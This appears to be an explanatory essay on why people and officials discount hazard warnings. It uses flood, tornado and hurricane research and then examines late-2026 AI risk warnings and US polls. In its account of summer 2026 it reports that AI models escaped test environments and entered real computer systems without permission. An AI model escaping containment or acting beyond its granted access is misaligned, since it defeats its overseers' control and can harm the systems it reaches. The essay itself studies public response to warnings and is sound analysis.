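# Why publics and officials discount warnings about hazards they cannot yet perceive

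## How a warning leads to action, and where it fails

A warning is a message telling people that a hazard may harm them, usually with advice on what to do. People often do less than advised, or act late. Social scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and industrial accidents, and more recently in pandemics. The same problem now arises with warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and company heads say future systems could do catastrophic damage, while most of the people they address know AI as a chatbot.

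Discounting a warning means giving it less weight, in belief or in action, than its sender asks for. This may or may not be a mistake. For example, a family that ignores a flood warning discounts it whether or not the warning is sound.

To find where people discount a warning, we need a model of what happens between the message and the response. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) presents a well-known one, based on research into how people respond to environmental hazards and disasters.

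### One household and one flood

Three kinds of information can start the process the model describes for a family asleep in a riverside house while heavy rain falls upstream. Environmental cues are direct sensory evidence of the hazard, such as the sound of rising water. Social cues come from what other people do, such as neighbours loading a car. The third kind is the warning itself.

People have to receive a warning before they can act on it. When the Guadalupe River in Texas flooded on 4 July 2025, the National Weather Service sent phone alerts to Kerr County at 1:14, 3:35 and 4:03 a.m. (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Most people were asleep, and some may have had no signal or had switched alerts off. The river rose 29 feet in three hours at one gauge, and more than 100 people died along it. Environmental cues also help only those who can interpret them. Many of the dead were visitors, and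 the engineer Kasey Faust says in the University of Texas at Austin's *For Those the Warnings Missed* (2026) that visitors "don't know what the river is supposed to sound like".

Germany had a similar problem in July 2021, when floods killed 184 people in two western states. For *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021*, Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,315 residents of those states. Of those surveyed, 35 percent in one state and 29 percent in the other said they had received no warning.

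The next stage is attention, which depends on what people expect, what else occupies them and how intrusive the signal is. Some German respondents complained that the most popular warning app had sent so many Covid-19 notices that they had stopped paying much attention to it. Attention is followed by comprehension, which in this model means understanding the literal words. Lindell and Perry give "millirem", a unit of radiation dose, as a term many readers will not understand. They also cite a tornado in Saragosa, Texas, where radio stations broadcast the warnings in English but the residents listened to Spanish-language stations.

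These early steps happen largely outside conscious thought. A family that sleeps through an alert never considers it, so they have not discounted it.

Suppose, though, that the mother wakes and reads the message. Lindell and Perry hold that her response now rests on three perceptions:

- **The threat.** What does she expect the flood to do to her own family, and how likely is that? Death, injury, damage to the house and disruption of work all count.
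- **The protective action.** Would leaving keep them safe, and what would it cost in money, time, effort and help from others?
- **The people giving advice.** Do they know what they are talking about, are they honest, and whose job is it to protect the family? Early research on earthquakes traced weak preparation to a belief that this was mainly the federal government's job.

These perceptions lead her to ask whether the threat is real, whether the family needs to act, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they must do it now. The last question causes a good deal of trouble because leaving home takes time and money that people would rather spend on other things, so they put it off until the danger seems close enough to justify the disruption. Many people under hurricane warnings wait until the last minute and don't allow for how bad weather and traffic will slow them down.

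A family that has firmly decided to leave may still be unable to because it has no car or safe road, or because a child is staying somewhere else. After the 2025 flood, Nim Kidd, the head of emergency management in Texas, told reporters that sending a message is different from receiving it, and that having a plan and the means to carry it out matters even more, according to the public radio station HPPR (2025).

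Lindell and Perry acknowledge that the model has limits. Few people go through every step in order, and a source with great credibility or the power to compel can sometimes get people to evacuate without explaining anything. Lindell and Perry expected some earlier factors, such as experience of a hazard, to affect what people do only by changing how much risk they perceive, but the few studies that tested this kind of link found that perceived risk accounted for only part of the effect. They also concede that it is still not entirely clear what moves people to protect themselves. The model is therefore more useful for identifying where a response can stall than for predicting who will leave. Lindell and Perry also conclude that poor responses to disaster come more often from inadequate information than from faulty reasoning, and that panic is rare.

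### Milling

A family will probably not leave after the first alert. They will look out of the window, ring a neighbour and turn on the television. Disaster researchers call this search for confirmation "milling". According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), milling occurs whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, write that people may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning unless someone explains clearly why they must act at once. With each new message, people again go through the steps of understanding it, believing it, applying it to themselves and deciding what to do.

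The tornado that killed 159 people in Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011 shows how long it can take for a warning to lead to action. Sirens sounded at 5:11 p.m., about 23 minutes before the tornado touched down. They stopped after three minutes, and several residents took the silence to mean that the danger had passed. The National Weather Service's *NWS Central Region Service Assessment Joplin, Missouri, Tornado* (2011) reports an analysis of interviews with 54 residents, each of whom had taken in between two and nine signs of danger before acting.

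The man with nine had heard the first siren while driving to a restaurant. The restaurant had shut its doors and turned him away, which convinced him that the threat was real. He drove on to another, where business was going on as usual and the staff seated him, and his sense of danger fell again. He took shelter only after reports on television and radio, a remark from another customer and an instruction from the management. The interviews were few and all with survivors, so they cannot show how often milling proved fatal. They do show in detail how milling happened, and how easily one social cue can cancel another.

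People behaved in much the same way during a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* recounts that most residents who answered researchers' questions looked for more information instead of seeking shelter at once.

Seeking confirmation can be reasonable. Lindell and Perry point out that successful confirmation can make people more likely to follow the advice. It also delays them, and whether the delay matters depends on how long the hazard takes to arrive. Some milling also makes up for warnings that contain too little information, such as a siren, which doesn't indicate what is coming or how bad it will be. In *Milling and Public Warnings* (2017), Wood, Mileti and colleagues tested mobile alerts of different lengths and found that longer ones made people less inclined to seek confirmation. They measured what people intended to do, which may differ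 from what they would do during a real warning.

### Four outcomes

Whether it is reasonable to discount a warning depends on the sender's record. A warning system can produce four results. The numbers below come from one of the oldest examples, the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing for eighteen regions of the United States in March 1884.

| | Hazard arrives | Hazard does not arrive |
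|---|---|---|
| **Sender warns** | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| **Sender stays silent** | Miss (a missed event): 23 | Correct silence: 2,680 |

About 97 percent of Finley's tornado forecasts were right. But a critic pointed out, as CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* recounts, that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98 percent of the time. Tornadoes are so rare that correct forecasts of no tornado far outnumber all other outcomes.

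Forecasters therefore rely on other measures. The probability of detection is the share of actual events that the sender warned about, here 28 of 51, or 55 percent. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no hazard followed, here 72 of 100. Newcastle University's *Contingency Table* explains that neither is enough alone, because a sender can raise the probability of detection by warning more often and lower the false alarm ratio by warning less. Modern forecasters still face this tension. *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), from the American research institute IDA, reports that the National Weather Service met its goal for reducing false alarms in nine of the last 12 years but consistently fell short on detection.

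A single false alarm is weak evidence about the quality of whoever issued it. If a missed hazard kills people and an unnecessary evacuation only deprives them of a night's sleep, a good warning system will produce many false alarms. Whether these weaken the response to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect) is a separate empirical question. Households also get a skewed view of a forecaster's record, because people rarely remember the nights when the forecaster was right not to issue a warning.

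### Three things that "discounting" can mean

People who complain that the public ignores warnings often conflate three responses. The first is disbelief, where a family warned of a flood thinks the warning is false. The second is low priority, where the family accepts that the river will rise but expects only a wet cellar, or worries more about other things. The third is inaction, where the family believes the warning and takes it seriously but still does not follow its advice.

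The German survey roughly measured each of these problems. Among people who had received a warning, only about 9 percent found it not credible, while 48 percent rated it highly credible. Yet just 15 percent expected very severe flooding, and 46 percent said they had lacked the knowledge to protect themselves. On these figures, disbelief was the smallest problem, and ranking the threat low was far more common. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported a similar response in Texas, where some people received the 2025 alerts but did not worry because floods often happen there.

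One caution is that Thieken and colleagues recruited mainly through Facebook and local newspapers, and people answered after the disaster, when memory may have adjusted to what happened. Another is that "discount" may be the wrong word for how some people responded. One local newspaper passed on the severe weather warning with advice to keep doors and windows closed and move things in the cellar to higher shelves. A household that did this, and then watched the water come up the stairs, had taken the warning as seriously as its advice required. Some of the 85 percent who did not foresee a very severe flood were probably in that position. Thieken and colleagues conclude that the warnings failed to convey how large the flood would be.

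Few respondents reported doing nothing, and the share was similar to that in other floods. But those who did act said their actions had little effect.

It matters whether a warning fails at belief, priority or action, because each failure needs a different remedy. A more trusted messenger may persuade people who doubt the warning but not help a family that has no car to evacuate in. The three also require different evidence. A poll that asks whether a hazard is dangerous measures belief. To measure priority, a pollster has to ask people to compare the hazard with other concerns, and researchers can learn whether people act only by looking at what they do.

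### Where AI differs from a storm

The strongest case for applying these findings to AI comes from Mileti and Peek, who conclude that the principles of human response are the same across floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals. Those principles might also apply to AI, but every hazard on that list strikes a particular place, and officials can usually tell residents what to do about it. Advanced AI differs in at least four ways.

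There is no agreement on where or when the hazards of AI would arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin that progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. The mother's last question, whether the family must act now, therefore has no answer. Lindell and Perry write that when a hazard has no deadline, people tend to stop searching for information and only monitor the threat passively. They are likely to continue this way until the threat becomes imminent or, with earthquakes, until the disaster strikes. Their example is a prediction of a 67 percent chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years.

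There is also no record of past events for the catastrophes that the gravest AI warnings describe, so nobody can fill in the four-outcome table for them. Finley's critics, by contrast, had 2,803 forecasts to check against the weather. Smaller harms from AI do have a record, and the *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, lists cyberattacks and misleading information among them. A warning without a date cannot become a false alarm, because its sender can always reply that the event is still to come. The public therefore lacks the usual way to judge whether to listen.

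A household also has no settled way to protect itself from a dangerous AI system. Under a flood warning, a family can go to higher ground. Under an AI warning, it might write to a legislator or avoid a product, but neither protects the family the way leaving a flood plain does. Most of the measures under discussion are ones that governments or companies would take. A family's inaction over AI is therefore weak evidence of disbelief. Mileti and Peek hold that a good warning covers the hazard, its location, its timing, guidance on what to do, and the source of the warning. People who warn about AI can seldom give the location, the timing or, for households, the guidance.

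Finally, some senders build the hazard they warn about. The closest precedent is the nuclear power plant, where the operator's staff detect the fault. But Mileti and Peek note that state, city or county officials, rather than the company, usually decide whether to warn the public. The head of an AI company who warns about AI speaks to the public directly, with unusual knowledge and an obvious commercial interest. In the model's terms, such a person may score high on expertise but low on trustworthiness.

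People do not always discount a danger they cannot perceive. They cannot sense radiation, yet during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to leave. Of those who evacuated, 83 percent cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

Applying findings about weather or disease warnings to AI is therefore reasoning by analogy, and each finding needs separate evidence from people responding to warnings about AI. That evidence may be hard to gather. Lindell and Perry suggest that people with only a vague idea of a hazard may hold no separate beliefs about its likelihood or its effects, and that a single question about how concerned they are may describe them more accurately than a detailed questionnaire. They had earthquakes in mind, but many people may have a similarly vague idea of advanced AI.

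## What people believed about AI danger in late 2026

In September 2026 several American polling organisations asked the public how dangerous AI is, and some asked directly about human survival. The answers are relevant to the common complaint that the public ignores warnings about AI, but they need some care to interpret because the polls took place during an unusual run of warnings from inside the industry.

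### The warnings, July to November 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted this option in case the technology advanced faster than they could keep up with, but they did not yet ask anyone to pause or slow down, as Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

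That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and of "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

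On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

On 30 November the company leaders spoke publicly again, within hours of each other. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government authority to block the training or release of models. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, point out that no new laws had been passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

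The polls on AI danger described below all date from September, so they measure how people reacted to the earlier warnings but not to the November ones.

### What the polls found

The firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico over three days, starting on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 17 percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, and news reports rounded this figure to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). When asked to choose, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent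 wanted to continue it.

Two more polls appeared within days. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public would rather slow development than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey conducted with The Economist from 18 to 21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

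Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 percent were somewhat concerned, and 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When offered four views of what American AI companies should do, 30 percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down.

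The largest sample came from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

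Judging by the concern they expressed, people in the United States did not ignore warnings about AI, and at most about a quarter dismissed them outright. In one respect the public went further than the employees who signed the July letter. The employees asked only for the means to slow AI at some later date, but two months after the letter, 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop.

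Views on whether AI threatens humanity depended less on party than one might expect. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The gaps were wider on whether AI is moving too fast and whether its risks are very serious.

All of this evidence comes from the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some officials elsewhere, including Burnham and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for caution that autumn, but their statements are weak evidence of public opinion there. People in a country where the September warnings got less news coverage might answer quite differently, in either direction.

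### Which danger people had in mind

Coxon and the company leaders were warning mainly about AI systems that escape human control. Many of the people who told pollsters they were worried may have been thinking instead of humans misusing AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

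The AP-NORC result on pace is even less specific. A person can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs, electricity use or schoolwork without ever having thought about extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

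So these high totals may include some people who discount the warnings. People can accept that AI is dangerous while giving less weight to the particular danger the sender has in mind. This is rarely a problem with flood warnings, since everyone who believes one expects the same danger.

### Where AI ranked against other issues

Concern about a hazard says little about its priority, and the congressional elections of 3 November gave pollsters a reason to measure priority directly. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), the answers were:

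| Issue | Share naming it among the most important |
|---|---|
| Economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

People could name as many issues as they liked, so they did not have to choose between AI and the economy. Even so, about two-thirds did not name AI.

Other polls ranked the same issues highest. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran, according to *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Associated Press, 2026).

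Asking voters for a single top issue is a stricter test. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration, the war and AI. PBS News reports that the poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the result.

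People who warn that AI could kill everyone within a few years are asking the public to treat it as more urgent than petrol prices. Most voters did not, which is the clearest sign in the American data that people discounted the warnings. The pattern resembles the German floods of 2021, when more people underestimated the threat than disbelieved the warnings.

The ranking is an imperfect measure of concern about AI, though, partly because its categories overlap. A driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck might tell a pollster that his main issue is the economy. People were also answering about their vote, and an issue only helps voters choose if the parties differ on it. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. A voter who was terrified of AI but saw no difference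 between the candidates on it could sensibly vote on health care.

The 35 percent may also be close to the share of people who firmly hold the fear. In the Politico poll, 37 percent called the risk to humanity significant or almost certain, and in Quinnipiac's, 38 percent were very concerned. Nobody has shown that these are the same people. If they largely are, then most Americans with a strong fear of AI did consider it when voting, and the gap between concern and priority comes mostly from people whose concern was mild.

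### What people would give up

People who discount a warning may also be unwilling to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9 percent were opposed. For many respondents, slower development was not a sacrifice, because 53 percent in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

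The Politico question came closer to posing a real tradeoff because it weighed reducing risk against the significant potential benefits of advanced AI. Support for the cautious option was lower, at 48 percent. Other results suggest that people see benefits they could lose. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances, and about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll rated promoting technological innovation as highly important. But AP-NORC had people rate each goal separately, so they could call both innovation and human control very important without choosing between them.

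None of these questions mentioned a sacrifice that a household would notice, such as a higher tax, a smaller pension fund or a longer wait for a new medicine. The closest to a concrete choice was Quinnipiac's question about building an AI data centre in the respondent's own community, which 72 percent opposed and 21 percent supported. People may object to a large building that uses a lot of electricity for reasons unrelated to rogue AI, so this is weak evidence about how they view warnings of catastrophe. It does suggest that opposition is easy to find when an AI project is local. Yet only 30 percent of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran.

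### Why stated concern may overstate conviction

A poll answer takes a few seconds and doesn't commit the respondent to anything. Some respondents probably had no opinion about AI and human survival until an interviewer asked, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give about almost any danger. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent gave that answer.

The wording also sets a low bar, because Quinnipiac describes its finding as concern that future systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned about it, so the total is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. Public First did ask about the size of the risk, but "moderate" may mean one chance in three to one respondent and one in a hundred to another.

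Questions about slowing AI show how far the result can move with the choices on offer:

| What respondents judged | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |
| Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue | The Express Tribune |
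| Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Nearly half of respondents backed a halt when the alternative was to carry on, but fewer than a third did when they could choose to slow down instead. The samples differ and the polls were about two weeks apart, so wording may not account for all the difference. The Politico option also combined two opinions, that AI is already good enough and that a pause would reduce risk, so someone who was only tired of new AI products could have picked it. An advocate can find a poll to support either "most Americans want a pause" or "most Americans do not", so it is worth checking which options respondents had before believing either claim.

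All five polls also fell in the three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when AI danger was constantly in the headlines, and fear of a hazard may fade once the news moves on. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly", which suggests that part of the alarm was new. But the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life had barely changed since Quinnipiac's poll in March, well before the July letter, so a broad dislike of AI evidently came first. Pollsters would need to repeat the September questions in a quieter month, preferably with the same respondents, to find out whether the fear of extinction is as durable.

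Pollsters could improve on these measures fairly cheaply. They could ask people to name the country's biggest problem without showing them a list, to see whether they think of AI. They could give random halves of a sample different wordings and report both results. They could also ask for a numerical chance of catastrophe by a stated year, and ask the same about nuclear war and pandemics to distinguish people who fear AI in particular from those who are generally anxious.

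A conjoint experiment is a good way to measure how much priority people give to AI danger. Researchers show each person pairs of imaginary candidates or policies whose features vary at random, and the person chooses one from each pair. One policy might combine strict AI limits with a tax rise of a given size. The choices show how much of one thing people will accept in exchange for another, so researchers don't have to ask them how concerned they are.

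Useful records of action would be letters to legislators, donations, attendance at public hearings, and votes in contests where the candidates clearly disagreed about AI. Researchers would have to compare these with action on other issues that people rate as equally worrying, because most people who worry about an issue never write to a legislator about it.

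## The view that people judge a hazard by what they have seen and lived through

Many people who believe a warning still rate the danger as low. One explanation is that they judge a hazard by the examples they remember, so they give little weight to a warning about something worse. On this view, the Texans who dismissed the flood alerts of July 2025 had seen many floods and made the ordinary inference that this one would be like them.

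### The largest flood anyone remembers

The geographer Robert Kates made the classic case for this view in his 1962 research at the University of Chicago. He interviewed householders and business owners on the flood plain in LaFollette, Tennessee, which had flooded badly in 1950, and compared the town with five others. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, quote his conclusion that people on flood plains "appear very much to be prisoners of their experience". These people seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from the floods they had recently lived through. Kates blamed much of the difficulty of flood control on people's inability to conceive of floods "that have never occurred".

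Most of the people he interviewed in LaFollette saw the 1950 flood as one of a series rather than a freak event, but they struggled to picture a bigger one. A warning that the creek would rise twice as high as in 1950 would have reached people who accepted that floods recur but still pictured one the size of the 1950 flood.

The effect of experience also faded. Travis, in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates (1929-2018)*, highlights a passage about business owners who stocked up on sandbags right after a flood. They gradually got rid of the sand but kept the bags, and by the time they were interviewed, they were no longer sure where the bags were.

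Kates also found that engineers often stated guesses as fact. One calculation of the thousand-year flood on the local creek was about one and a half times as large as another source's *maximum* probable flood. An official who relies on such figures is not limited to personal memory but may not realise how uncertain they are.

The comparison between towns is weaker evidence. In Darlington, Wisconsin, where floods were frequent, people had set up a local warning system and done work upstream, whereas in Desert Hot Springs, California, where floods were rare, people had done almost nothing. That fits the view, but people who weighed costs against benefits would behave the same way, because flood defences pay for themselves sooner where floods are frequent.

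### Why most people's experience contains no disaster

Simple arithmetic shows why personal experience is a poor guide to rare hazards. A 1-in-100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, so each year has a 99 percent chance of passing without one. If the years are independent, the chance of 20 such years in a row is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The chance of seeing at least one such flood in 20 years is therefore 18 percent. Most people who have lived on a flood plain for 20 years have never seen one, and even after 70 years about half have not.

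If everyone estimates the yearly risk of a flood from how often they saw one in their own 20 years, the 82 percent who saw none will put the risk at zero. The other 18 percent will put it at one in 20 or higher, at least five times too high. These estimates average out to the correct 1 percent, but a large majority of people underestimate the danger.

Neighbours can't do much to correct the error. A flood usually strikes a whole town at once, so people who live on the same flood plain have nearly the same experience of floods. Someone who doubts a warning and asks a neighbour will hear about the same 20 years without a flood.

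Psychologists call choices based on outcomes a person has seen "decisions from experience." Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared people who read the odds of two gambles with people who had to learn about them by sampling outcomes one at a time. Those who read the odds chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled chose as if they gave them too little. One reason is that people stop sampling early. A person who draws ten times from a gamble with a 1-in-20 chance of a heavy loss has a 60 percent chance of never seeing the loss. Similarly, forecasters work from stated odds, while residents rely mostly on the sample of events they have experienced.

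Experience teaches people more about frequent hazards than about rare ones. A resident might think it equally likely that severe floods come once in 100 years or once in 1,000, and then live through 20 years without one. The chance of this is 82 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second. Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, moves her from 50–50 to about 45–55, so she has learned very little. If her first possibility had been a flood every ten years, the chance of 20 years without one would have been only 12 percent, and she could nearly rule that possibility out.

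Rare disasters matter a great deal. Slovic and colleagues cite a finding that floods with less than a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year did half the damage from major floods. A catastrophe from advanced AI is a more extreme case, since nobody has experienced one and most people's experience of AI consists of exchanges with a chatbot.

### How protection removes experience

Flood defences make people's experience an even poorer guide to the hazard. Levees, Ludy explains, "filter" out small floods and so change how likely flooding seems, which encourages people to settle on land they might otherwise have avoided. A flood large enough to overtop the levee then reaches more houses, whose owners have even less experience of flooding.

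Slovic and colleagues suspect that partial flood protection gave residents a false sense of security and led to overdevelopment. They give the example of Pennsylvania, where some 66 dams protected the area that flooded during Hurricane Agnes in 1972, yet the damage exceeded $3 billion. Nationally, the US government had spent more than $10 billion on flood control since 1936 while average yearly losses rose. False security and overdevelopment probably do not fully explain the rising losses, because Kates also listed better damage records and a short run of worse flooding among the possible causes.

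The people behind a levee had learned, correctly, that it held back ordinary floods, but this told them little about floods it was not built to stop.

### Hazards people know from the news

People also judge hazards they have never experienced. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. This often works because common events are usually easier to remember. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as a recent disaster or a vivid film, makes an event memorable.

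Slovic and colleagues tested the idea on 41 causes of death. They gave college students 106 pairs and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American. Asthma was about 21 times as likely to kill as a tornado, but only 42 percent of the students chose asthma. A separate group rated how often they had come across each cause in the media and in their own lives. Differences in these ratings correlated at 0.57 with the first group's errors, so exposure accounted for about a third of the variation, and the rest had other sources.

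If second-hand examples count as experience, the view can explain why people sometimes fear what they have never perceived, as many did at Three Mile Island. It might also explain why most Americans told pollsters in September 2026, after weeks of alarming headlines, that they were concerned about AI and human survival. But this wider version is harder to refute, because a supporter can find something in news, films or imagination to fit almost any level of fear. Slovic and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring exposure separately from the judgments they wanted to explain, and anyone who applies the idea to AI should do the same.

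A further experiment suggests that long practice is only a partial remedy. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes showing people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People judged the diagram about as complete when half the causes were missing as when none had been removed. Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were about as likely to miss the gaps. This gives some reason to expect officials and technical advisers to overlook possibilities that nobody has shown them, even in fields they know well.

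### When disaster almost happens

Experience can mislead people even when it brings them close to the hazard. Slovic and colleagues give the example of bad drivers, who drive too fast and follow too closely but still make trip after trip without an accident. Each safe arrival seems to them to prove their skill, and they see little need for a seat belt.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but, by luck, did not, such as a hurricane that turns away from a town a few hours before landfall. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) proposed that information about such events can wrongly lower people's sense of risk. According to Newswise, their studies of floods and hurricanes found that both professional risk experts and members of the public took less protective action if they had experienced a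 near miss.

The same researchers then found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes their finding that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more cautious. If a storm brings a tree down a metre from a child's bedroom, one family may conclude that the house held and another that it almost failed.

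A later hurricane experiment compared these two kinds of near miss with no information about the past. People who learned of an earlier near miss that did no harm were less likely to protect themselves than either people who learned nothing or people whose near miss included some conspicuous harm. Dillon therefore writes that a close call might or might not make people more likely to evacuate next time.

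Whether people are wrong to relax depends on why they escaped. A household spared because a storm changed course by chance has learned nothing about how well its roof would hold, but some extra confidence is reasonable if the storm arrived at full strength and the roof held. The researchers confined their definition to escapes by luck, but households often can't tell luck from good construction.

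People can also find it hard to tell a near miss from a false alarm, as Mackie notes in the briefing *False Alarms and Near Misses*. A resident who evacuated before a storm turned away may remember only that the forecasters were wrong.

Much of the evidence on near misses comes from people responding to imaginary storms, with nothing at stake. Because the researchers controlled what people knew, it is good evidence that the interpretation of a near miss matters, but weaker evidence about how many households in a real storm would stay put because of the last one. Officials who want to encourage the more cautious interpretation would have to make the danger feel close, and that may not change behaviour.

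### Fearing the wind and forgetting the water

People who expect a hazard can also misjudge which part of it is most likely to kill them. Meyer, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception*, surveyed coastal residents as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012, so the answers did not depend on later recall. Residents overestimated the chance that hurricane-force winds would reach their homes but underestimated the damage such winds could do. They also thought wind was the greatest threat, although water causes most hurricane deaths in the United States.

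These residents overestimated the chance that the storm would hit them. A forecaster who responded by stressing how likely the storm was would have repeated what they already believed and left them unprepared for the danger from the sea.

Experience is a plausible reason that coastal residents focus on a hurricane's wind more than its storm surge. Wind reaches many more homes, so many residents have sat through a windy night but few have seen seawater in their street. The phone surveys used in *Decision science perspectives on hurricane vulnerability*, conducted before four hurricanes between 2010 and 2012, do not establish that experience is the cause. A hurricane's official category, from 1 to 5, is based on wind speed alone, which could lead people to focus on wind even if they had never been through a storm. The paper also lists poor mental models of storm risk and short-sightedness about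 time and place among five obstacles to self-protection, so experience is only one possible explanation.

The confusion matters because expectations about wind seem to influence who leaves. In *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, Huang (2014) analysed surveys of households that had faced the two storms in 2005. He was surprised to find that expected water damage influenced their decision less than expected wind damage. He notes that people associated wind with injury and disruption to jobs and services, so their expectations about wind may partly have reflected how bad they thought the storm would be overall. A family in a sturdy house near the shore could still judge correctly that the house would withstand the wind, and so stay and be exposed to the surge.

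### What predicts who leaves

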